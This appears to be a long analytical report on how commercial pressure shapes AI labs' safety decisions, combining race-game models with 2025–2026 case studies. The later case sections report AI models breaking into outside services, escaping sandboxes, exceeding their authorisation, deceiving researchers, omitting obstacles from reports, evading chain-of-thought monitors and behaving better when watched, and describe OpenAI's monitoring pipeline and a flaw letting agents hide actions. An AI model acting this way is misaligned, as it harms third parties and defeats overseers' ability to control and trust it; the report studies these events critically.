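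Access to archived models would solve much of this, but the lab would be paying for outsiders to find faults in products it no longer sells.

### The experiments nobody hears about

Nobody outside the labs knows how often or why they abandon experiments that are hard to interpret. The known cases are a poor sample because each became public for an unusual reason. Lewis and his colleagues mentioned their abandoned setup in one sentence, to explain why they had held one program fixed, and most people heard of it only through the headlines. DeepSeek published R1-Zero because it considered the model a success. Meta's Behemoth became public because the company had announced it too early and insiders talked to reporters.

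Suppose outsiders know of ten abandoned experiments of this kind. If labs disclose half of all such experiments, there have been 20, but if they disclose one in a thousand, there have been 10,000. The ten known cases fit both estimates equally well, so they can't show whether commercial pressure ends promising work often or hardly ever.

Other sciences have the same difficulty, which the psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the "file drawer problem" in 1979. For "Publication Bias in the Social Sciences" (2014), Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 studies, both published and unpublished. They could do this because the studies came from a program that runs survey experiments for researchers and keeps a list of every one. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found nothing. Most of the unpublished studies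 had never reached a journal because the researchers hadn't bothered to write them up.

Labs could probably compile a list of stopped experiments, since their computing systems log who ran what and for how long. An outside auditor could then draw a random sample and ask the researchers why they stopped. Even a sample of 200 would show whether running out of computing time was a common reason. No lab has published anything of the kind, and labs have little commercial reason to do so unless record-keeping laws or their investors demand it.

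## How commercial incentives act on safety decisions in theory

A safety decision is a choice to test, delay, restrict, withdraw or stop a system because of the harm it might do. It affects people outside the lab, whereas a lab that drops a puzzling experiment mostly loses its own chance to learn something. Economists study safety decisions with games, which are simple mathematical models in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. Games show which assumptions lead to a race and which lead to caution, but they can't predict what a particular lab will do.

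### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs share a market worth $10 billion. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each lab has a new model and can either test it for a few months or ship it now. If both make the same choice, they get $5 billion each. If one ships while the other tests, the one that ships gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion.

An untested model has a 10% chance of causing $40 billion in damage, and a tested model has a 2% chance. Each lab pays a tenth of the damage its own model causes, and other people bear the rest. The expected damage is therefore $4 billion for an untested model, of which the lab pays $0.4 billion, and $0.8 billion for a tested one, of which it pays $0.08 billion. Subtracting these payments from sales gives the following results, in billions of dollars:

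| | Lab B tests | Lab B ships |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | 4.92 each | A gets 1.92, B gets 7.6 |
| Lab A ships | A gets 7.6, B gets 1.92 | 4.6 each |

Lab A earns more by shipping whether Lab B tests (7.6 against 4.92) or ships (4.6 against 1.92). Lab B reasons the same way, so both ship and earn 4.6 each, although each would have earned 4.92 if both had tested. Outsiders lose far more than the labs do, because their share of the expected damage rises from $1.44 billion when both labs test to $7.2 billion when both ship.

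Making the labs pay for more of the damage would help, but in this example they would have to pay for nearly all of it. Shipping brings in an extra $3 billion of sales whatever the other lab does, while testing reduces expected damage by $3.2 billion. So testing is the better choice for a lab only if it pays for at least 93.75% of the damage (3/3.2).

That threshold depends heavily on the value of a head start. If shipping early brought in $1 billion, a lab would test as long as it bore at least about 31% of the damage. If the market doubled to $20 billion and the possible damage stayed the same, a head start would be worth $6 billion, and a lab would ship early even if it had to pay for all the damage.

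Because labs release models repeatedly, two labs could agree that each will keep testing as long as the other does. A lab that broke this agreement would gain $2.68 billion once and then lose $0.32 billion in every later round, because both labs would ship instead of testing from then on. The losses would take nine rounds to exceed the gain. A lab that expects one release to decide the contest has no reason to consider those later losses.

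### Racing for a single prize

In the two-lab game, the labs take risks partly because most of the damage would fall on other people. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that developers may take risks with safety even when a disaster would leave them with nothing. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

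Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, a team gets 1 if it succeeds and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for "enmity". An enmity of 0 means that the team doesn't mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing increases its expected payoff by s × e. The extra danger reduces its expected payoff by ε if it wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, the team chooses full safety.

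When μ and the enmity e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. Anything that makes a disaster look worse compared with losing has the same effect as lower enmity.

More information can make the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% whether each team learns just its own capability or both teams know everything. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will drop precautions to stay ahead.

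More competitors can also reduce the danger. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting (μ = 6, e = 0.5), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, each one keeps racing even though it expects the outcome to be bad.

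Racing under those conditions can be rational, Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If it stays out, its rivals race anyway with a 20% chance of catastrophe, so it expects to lose 20. If it joins, the chance rises to 25%, but the firm also has a one-in-three chance of winning a prize worth 40 if there is no catastrophe. On average it loses 25 and gains 10, for a net loss of 15. That is better than losing 20, though the firm would prefer that nobody raced.

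If joining made no difference to the chance of catastrophe, the firm would expect to lose 20 from it either way, so this loss would not affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether a player deploys or waits. This helps explain how executives can sincerely warn about a danger while building the technology that creates it. It also gives every lab an excuse, because each can claim that its own contribution changes nothing.

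These results depend on who bears the harm from an accident or misuse. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which a developer that ignores safety moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out only its own gains, which gives it a direct reason to be careful. This fits reasonably well for a lab that loses its own data in a botched experiment, but not for one whose model helps someone start a pandemic, since most of that harm falls on other people.

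### How much of the race is about winning?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons labs race: the prize for arriving first, and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it adds. In the model, three labs divide their computing power between serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. Safety knowledge accumulates, and a year of accumulation at the normal rate reduces later danger by about 64%. Going slower helps because more of this knowledge has accumulated by the time the most dangerous models arrive.

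The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized the labs' joint payoff would extend the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Removing the prize for being first would achieve more than 90% of that reduction in risk, even if each lab still ignored the danger it posed to the others.

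The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, removing the prize closes 69% of the gap. Removing the prize also closes less of the gap if the other cause is removed first. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half of their computing into capability research, as the scenario assumed. The calculation therefore shows how much labs would have to care about winning to behave that way, not whether they do.

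Gan also finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are a little more hopeful, and find that a firm that credibly commits to going slower can lead its competitors to slow down too. In both models, however, one firm's promise is not a substitute for a common rule.

### When rivals might slow down without a rule

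Fear of a shared disaster can also hold companies back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any time and watch each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and when the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, restraint can be stable but racing cannot. At intermediate levels of risk, either is possible, so firms with the same technology and profits might race or slow down depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient owners favor restraint. Under restraint, a firm that falls behind races to catch up, so a leader that breaks away gains only a temporary advantage and exposes itself to the danger.

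The firms compare the risk only with their own profits. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both firms raced, and by 10% if they did safety research. If racing also carried a constant 8% annual chance of disaster, two firms starting level with safety would both be better off racing, because the extra 10 percentage points of growth would outweigh the risk to them. Few people outside the firms would accept that risk for faster profit growth. Rivalry is only part of the problem in this case, because the firms would choose to race even if they could make a binding agreement not to.

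Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their latest models, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous, but Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information only to work out how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and react. Real labs release models every few months and can react to one another, which favors openness. But if labs come to believe that the next release will decide the race, the older result suggests that openness could make the race more dangerous.

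### Labs and their business customers

Race models leave out customers, or give them no way to reward safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) focuses on them. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer travelers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. The provider's training improves the model for every agency, while an agency's training improves only its own chatbot.

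The provider invests first, then negotiates fees with each business. The businesses then decide how much training to add and finally compete for sales. More safety training lowers the cost of accidents, but each additional example helps less than the one before.

In the model, the businesses invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals, and its gain comes largely at their expense. With five businesses selling moderately similar products, and plausible-looking values for the model's other parameters, Tsoy's formulas give a total level of safety training about 53% above the most profitable one for the industry. That level is still slightly below what would be best for the public once consumers' gains from cheaper products are included.

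The provider has the opposite problem, because its safety work benefits all five businesses but it has to bargain for a share of the benefit. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the provider charges a flat fee, it receives half of what its work saves them. If it charges by the token, its share falls to about 43% in this example, because the businesses use the model less. The per-token case may be more relevant to Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from pay-per-use sales. The businesses would together be willing to pay for more safety work by the provider, but they don't because each negotiates alone.

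Of these models, the supply-chain model is the most encouraging about commercial pressure, but it covers the mildest harms. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents become predictably rarer as training data grows. The measure of welfare also leaves out the direct harm accidents cause consumers.

### Work that is hard to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), explains why companies might neglect safety even when everyone in charge values it. It discusses paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly.

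Suppose an engineer at a lab is happy to divide a 40-hour week between improving a product and looking for dangerous behavior in it. The lab can measure the product work, so it starts paying a $100 bonus for each hour's worth of improvement. Every hour spent looking for dangers now costs the engineer $100 in lost bonus. The lab can't offer a matching bonus for safety, because it can't tell a careful search that found nothing from a careless one. If the safety work is essential, the lab does better to pay a fixed salary and ask the engineer to do both.

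Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose client can measure speed but not attention to detail. The proof assumes that time spent on one task is taken from the other, and that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. Neither assumption is quite true at a lab. The model also assumes that people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it, which seems reasonable for many safety researchers.

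Their remedy is to have some staff do the measurable work for strong rewards and others do the rest for a fixed salary. A company that sets up a separate safety team follows this advice, but someone still has to divide computing time between that team and the product teams. An executive making that choice can see next month's revenue but not the accidents that a safety study would prevent. Giving staff shares in the company creates a similar problem for everyone, including the safety team, if the share price responds to sales more reliably than to hidden risks.

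Sometimes the two kinds of work help each other. If practicing basic skills also makes it easier to teach higher-level thinking, a reward for test scores can improve both. Some safety research has also improved the product, so a lab would have wanted it even if it cared only about sales. In "Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback" (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to do what users asked. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models also made up facts less often.

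### The case that safety sells

Customers don't want an AI agent that deletes their files, invents legal cases or leaks their data. A bank may refuse to buy a model until it sees evidence that the model is reliable. Spending money to prevent harms like these improves a lab's product, and a competitor that neglects safety loses sales. Such preferences would change the most important assumption in the two-lab game. If buyers preferred the tested model, so that the careful lab got $6 billion and the other $4 billion, both labs would test even though each still paid only a tenth of the damage.

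This argument also applies to faults that customers discover later, because they affect a firm's reputation. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in "The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance" (1981) that a firm will keep its quality high if it expects to earn enough from future sales. A firm that cheats its customers saves money once, but loses those future sales when the customers find out.

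Suppose that in the two-lab game, a lab that causes an accident loses future profits as well as paying its tenth of the damage, which is $4 billion. Testing reduces the chance of an accident by 8 percentage points, so it is worth giving up $3 billion in sales if an accident would cost the lab at least $37.5 billion. The lost future profits would therefore have to be at least $33.5 billion, which is less than 3% of Anthropic's value at the end of its first day of trading. For a company valued this highly, even a small reduction in customers' trust could matter more than a large fine. But a head start that led to lasting control of the market would also be worth far more than $3 billion.

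Profit can also pay for safety research, which needs expensive hardware, skilled staff and access to the newest models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources can reduce the risk when there are only a few firms, because each can spend more on both safety and speed. Above their critical number of firms, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. Even with few firms, extra resources make AI arrive sooner. Revenue may therefore support safety research in a market with two or three leading labs and mostly fund faster development in a more crowded one, but nobody knows what the real critical number is.

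### Who gets hurt, and can the buyer tell?

Whether commercial incentives favor safety depends on the kind of harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that markets discipline companies much better for accidents that hurt a product's users than for those that hurt other people. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so his enthusiasm for insurance calls for some caution, but the distinction between the two kinds of accident has support from other industries.

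In "Crisis in the Cockpit?" (1989), Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that investors marked down an airline's shares after a crash only when the airline was at fault. Passengers' own lives are at risk in a crash, so they have good reason to change airlines. In "The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations" (2005), Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies that broke environmental laws also lost market value, but by about as much as their legal penalties, so their customers had apparently not punished them for harming other people.

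Even customers who would suffer the harm themselves need some way to recognize a safe product. George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) used second-hand cars to describe what happens when they have none. Suppose half of the AI systems on sale are safe and worth $100 to a buyer, and half are unsafe and worth $40. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about $70. If a safe system costs $80 to provide, its seller leaves the market, and soon only the unsafe ones remain.

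*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes a user study that simulates a market with good and bad AI systems and varies how much information users get about them. Even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption, as long as it reliably identifies the bad systems. The badge in the study was about accuracy, which users care about, but a badge showing that a model was unlikely to help terrorists might not change what anyone bought.

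Reputation can partly make up for what buyers can't see, but Trout notes that it becomes less effective as competition grows. Going by Klein and Leffler's argument, this may be because competition reduces the future profits that a careless firm stands to lose.

| | Buyers can judge safety before paying | Buyers can't judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer suffers | A business tries out invoice software and counts the errors. Market pressure is strong. | A coding agent very rarely destroys a database. Pressure depends on reputation and contracts. |
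| Someone else suffers | A buyer wants fake pictures of a real person. Market pressure may favor the harmful product. | A model could help someone make a biological weapon. Market pressure is weakest. |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace. A lab that loses a customer to a competitor finds out within weeks, but it may never learn that its model contributed to a fraud or to many bad medical decisions.

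The best reply from people who expect markets to produce safety is that the same fault can hurt both customers and strangers. An agent that ignores its instructions might delete a customer's files or break into someone else's server. If a lab fixes the underlying fault to please its customers, it protects strangers too.

How reassuring this is depends on whether the lab fixes the underlying cause. It could instead train the model to behave well on the kinds of tasks customers check, or block the particular actions they have complained about. Those fixes are often quicker and may satisfy customers just as well. This is especially concerning for a model that recognizes when someone is watching, as Astra often did in tests, because it could become more reliable in every way a buyer can observe without becoming safer where buyers can't see.

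An accident at one lab can also damage the reputations of the others. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant in 1979 turned many Americans against nuclear power. Trout thinks an equivalent AI accident could turn people against the whole AI industry. Each lab would benefit if the others took more care, but a lab that pays to prevent such an accident also protects its competitors and can't charge them for it.

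### Can companies cancel out other people's safety work?

Some people in AI safety worry that companies will respond to outside help by doing less themselves. A company has commercial reasons to do a certain amount of safety work. If a charity pays for research that the company would soon have done anyway, the company can spend the money it saves on something else, and the total amount of safety work stays about the same.

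Tsoy's formulas give an exact version of this effect. Suppose each business wants 100 units of safety training in total. If the provider's work is worth 30 units to it, the business adds 70. If the provider doubles its contribution to 60, the business adds only 40. The total doesn't rise until the provider contributes more than 100. By the same logic, a charity that funded a lab's safety work would mostly save the lab money.

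In practice, people rarely cancel out safety improvements completely. Sam Peltzman argued in "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975) that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which wiped out the benefit. But in 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat-belt laws had saved lives, and they saw no significant sign of riskier driving.

Outside safety research can displace only work that companies would otherwise have done themselves. Companies have little commercial reason to study a danger that customers will never notice, so outside research on it probably adds to the total. Outside work can also lead companies to do more for safety by making caution less costly. If a charity built a free testing tool that shortened the delay in the two-lab game enough that shipping early won less than $320 million in extra sales, both labs would test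 without any change in the law.

Small, visible accidents make companies, governments and the public take AI risks more seriously. Safety work that prevents small accidents but not large ones might therefore delay the response that would have prevented a disaster. That is a poor reason to let accidents happen, because they hurt people, the public may draw the wrong lesson from them, and the first serious accident may not be small. A lab can give much of the same warning by publishing its near misses.

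## What labs did when safety and revenue conflicted

In the two-lab game, each lab ships early unless it has to pay for nearly all the damage. Real labs have sometimes put sales or speed first and sometimes accepted a delay. Most of the known delays came after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Labs rarely disclose how much revenue they expected from a model they held back, so most estimates of what a delay cost are guesses. Nearly all the evidence about safety comes from the lab that made the decision.

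### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

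Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time but had no test for it in its launch process. It decided to trust the users and launched the update. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

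OpenAI did not say how much revenue was at stake. Holding back one routine update would probably have cost very little at first. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a small change in how often they came back would have mattered. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who tried the update were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily.

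The decision could also have been an honest mistake. The testers' complaint was vague, and a company that put every hunch ahead of its data would release very little. Still, OpenAI had good tools for measuring whether people liked a model, but its launch process included no measure of whether the model flattered them. Holmström and Milgrom would have expected the company to favor the goal it could measure.

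OpenAI admitted that it had made the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

### A clause about less careful rivals

Nine days before that update, OpenAI had revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development too.

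Under the revision, OpenAI could also adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set itself four conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

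Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the line included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival. The obvious worry is that if one lab is careless, another will use that as a reason to be less careful. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little risk, so OpenAI could honestly conclude that the overall risk had hardly changed.

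The same reasoning is the best defense of the clause. If the dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, OpenAI may lose customers by keeping strict safeguards that protect almost nobody. Announcing such an exception beforehand is also better than inventing one under pressure. OpenAI didn't tie the clause to any product or new safety finding, so nobody can say how much revenue it was meant to protect.

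The framework is still in use, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it, and it is unclear whether the clause will survive. In a separate document about its legal obligations, OpenAI calls the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and it applied the High and Critical levels to a model it released in November. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, and under its own conditions the company would have to announce any use.

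The staffing behind the framework is also in dispute. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

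Anthropic had a lot to lose from a pause. Earlier that month it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and its sales were growing very fast. But it didn't say that any particular model was about to trigger the old pledge, so the revenue at stake is impossible to estimate.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Gan's model partly supports this, because in the model one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. The old pledge was also only a promise that Anthropic could have broken.

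A pledge to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, because a lab is then most tempted to skimp on safety. Under the new policy, Anthropic expects to pause mainly when it is well ahead of its rivals. The company still paused some of its training that summer, but dropping the pledge made it harder for outsiders to predict when it would pause.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

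In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. It said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organizations that build or defend important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also offered them up to $100 million of free use.

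Anthropic gave up sales of the model to everyone else, but the number is hard to estimate because the company was short of hardware, and a general release might have displaced sales of its other models. The restriction was also good publicity, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell is telling customers and investors how capable its next products will be.

These motives don't make the safety reason false. The danger was specific, and giving defenders a head start was a sensible response. This case is the clearest example of a lab holding back a model before the summer's break-ins embarrassed the industry. But Anthropic restricted one model without slowing its work on the next, and by June it had published safety results for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

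### The training pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then resumed this work in stages.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

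OpenAI said that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no total. It did estimate that its new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. This is a more convincing sacrifice than a two-week pause because the expense is ongoing.

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and look at the model's actions and reasoning. If the system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

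Sales probably suffered little, since Fortune reports that work on customer-facing products continued. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to act, because its agents had broken into other companies' computers and a second break-in could have brought lawsuits and new laws. But the company had concluded on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, for which its own framework requires safeguards during development. So the framework may have had some influence on the decision.

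In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from their isolated environments, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed training without internet access. OpenAI said the agents had found no route to the internet that was easy to exploit without its monitors detecting them.

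Eleven days is not long for repairs on that scale, although agents can search for flaws much faster than people can. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier review by two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier.

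On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests. In "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused training in its riskier environments for several weeks.

The pause did not visibly hurt Anthropic's revenue, which was higher from July to September than in the whole first half of the year. That isn't strong evidence that pausing costs little, because customers were paying for models Anthropic had already trained. Any loss from the pause would show up later, if the next model arrived late.

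### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was much closer to producing revenue than the models in these training runs, as OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was a major improvement at working without human help. But in internal tests it ignored instructions, went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't release the model, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar".

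OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, or roughly $109 million a day. If GPT-6.1 would have raised revenue by 10%, which is only a guess, the delay cost OpenAI between about $185 million and $510 million, depending on when in October it had planned to release the model. This amount is 2% to 5% of its third-quarter operating loss.

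The decision appears to match the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, because it blocked a launch over a model's behavior. It was easier to make because OpenAI had plenty of new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and two smaller models the week before. It was also easier because an agent that exceeds its authority is a bad product. A business that lets software act in its name would be angry to find that the software had opened other applications without permission.

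Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done. Worryingly, its replacement, GPT-6.2, still had trouble reporting its work. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles in its reports. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

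OpenAI was willing to release GPT-6.2 even though it was worse than the model already on sale in some respects that matter for safety. It may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1, since OpenAI compared it with the older GPT-6. The launch came two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and OpenAI advertised that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

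The next day, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI cited its training pauses and GPT-6.1 as evidence that it was pacing its work. It said its new requirements slowed releases. The two accounts are compatible, since a lab can test more carefully than before and still feel pressure to launch by a certain week.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI gave the US regulator a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026, which allowed it to list its shares that year. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, saying it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He wanted OpenAI to stay private while it worked out what safety would require and how companies and governments could cooperate.

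A private company has more freedom than a public one to spend money on safety, because it doesn't have to explain a disappointing quarter to stock market investors. Altman said that nobody should accept a 10% chance of killing everyone by the end of the decade. Anyone who takes that risk seriously has good reason to want fewer outside pressures on the company.

But OpenAI had mostly made this decision already. Financial Express (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff in August that the company would be public in 2027, though she left open an earlier date if business picked up. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March and didn't urgently need more.

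OpenAI's finances also made it less attractive to investors. Revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but the operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, disappointing shareholders who had hoped the company would catch up with Anthropic before listing. An article in Hindustan Times treats Altman's remark mainly as a dig at Anthropic, which was about to begin its own listing.

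A listing raises capital but doesn't generate revenue, and OpenAI could still raise capital elsewhere. By November it was raising money privately at a much higher valuation than in March. So postponing the listing probably cost OpenAI little, which makes it weak evidence that the company put safety first.

### Meta's delayed model

Meta's example is even harder to assess. ETV Bharat's "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (September 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The delay therefore supported his argument that companies can make these decisions themselves.

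Zuckerberg's account doesn't give enough detail to estimate the lost revenue or judge how serious the problem was. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so a late model costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Meta's earlier model Behemoth was also late, reportedly because of poor quality, and a model can easily have both kinds of problem.

### Amodei's call to slow down before his own listing

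Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was preparing to sell shares in his company when he published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", on the same day that Altman postponed OpenAI's listing. He argued that AI was improving faster than people's ability to control it, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his hope that "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if labs used the time for alignment research.

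Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models as its employees have. He wanted the United States to regulate the most advanced models, and he called for international rules that would include China. He proposed that labs coordinate voluntarily until US regulation was in place, with a government waiver so that their talks wouldn't break competition law.

The Hindustan Times article argues that none of this would seriously hurt Anthropic. Its models are already good enough for most of the businesses that pay for them, so slower progress would have little effect on its revenue. A general slowdown could even help Anthropic, because the developers of cheap open models, who have been winning customers from it and OpenAI, would have less chance to catch up.

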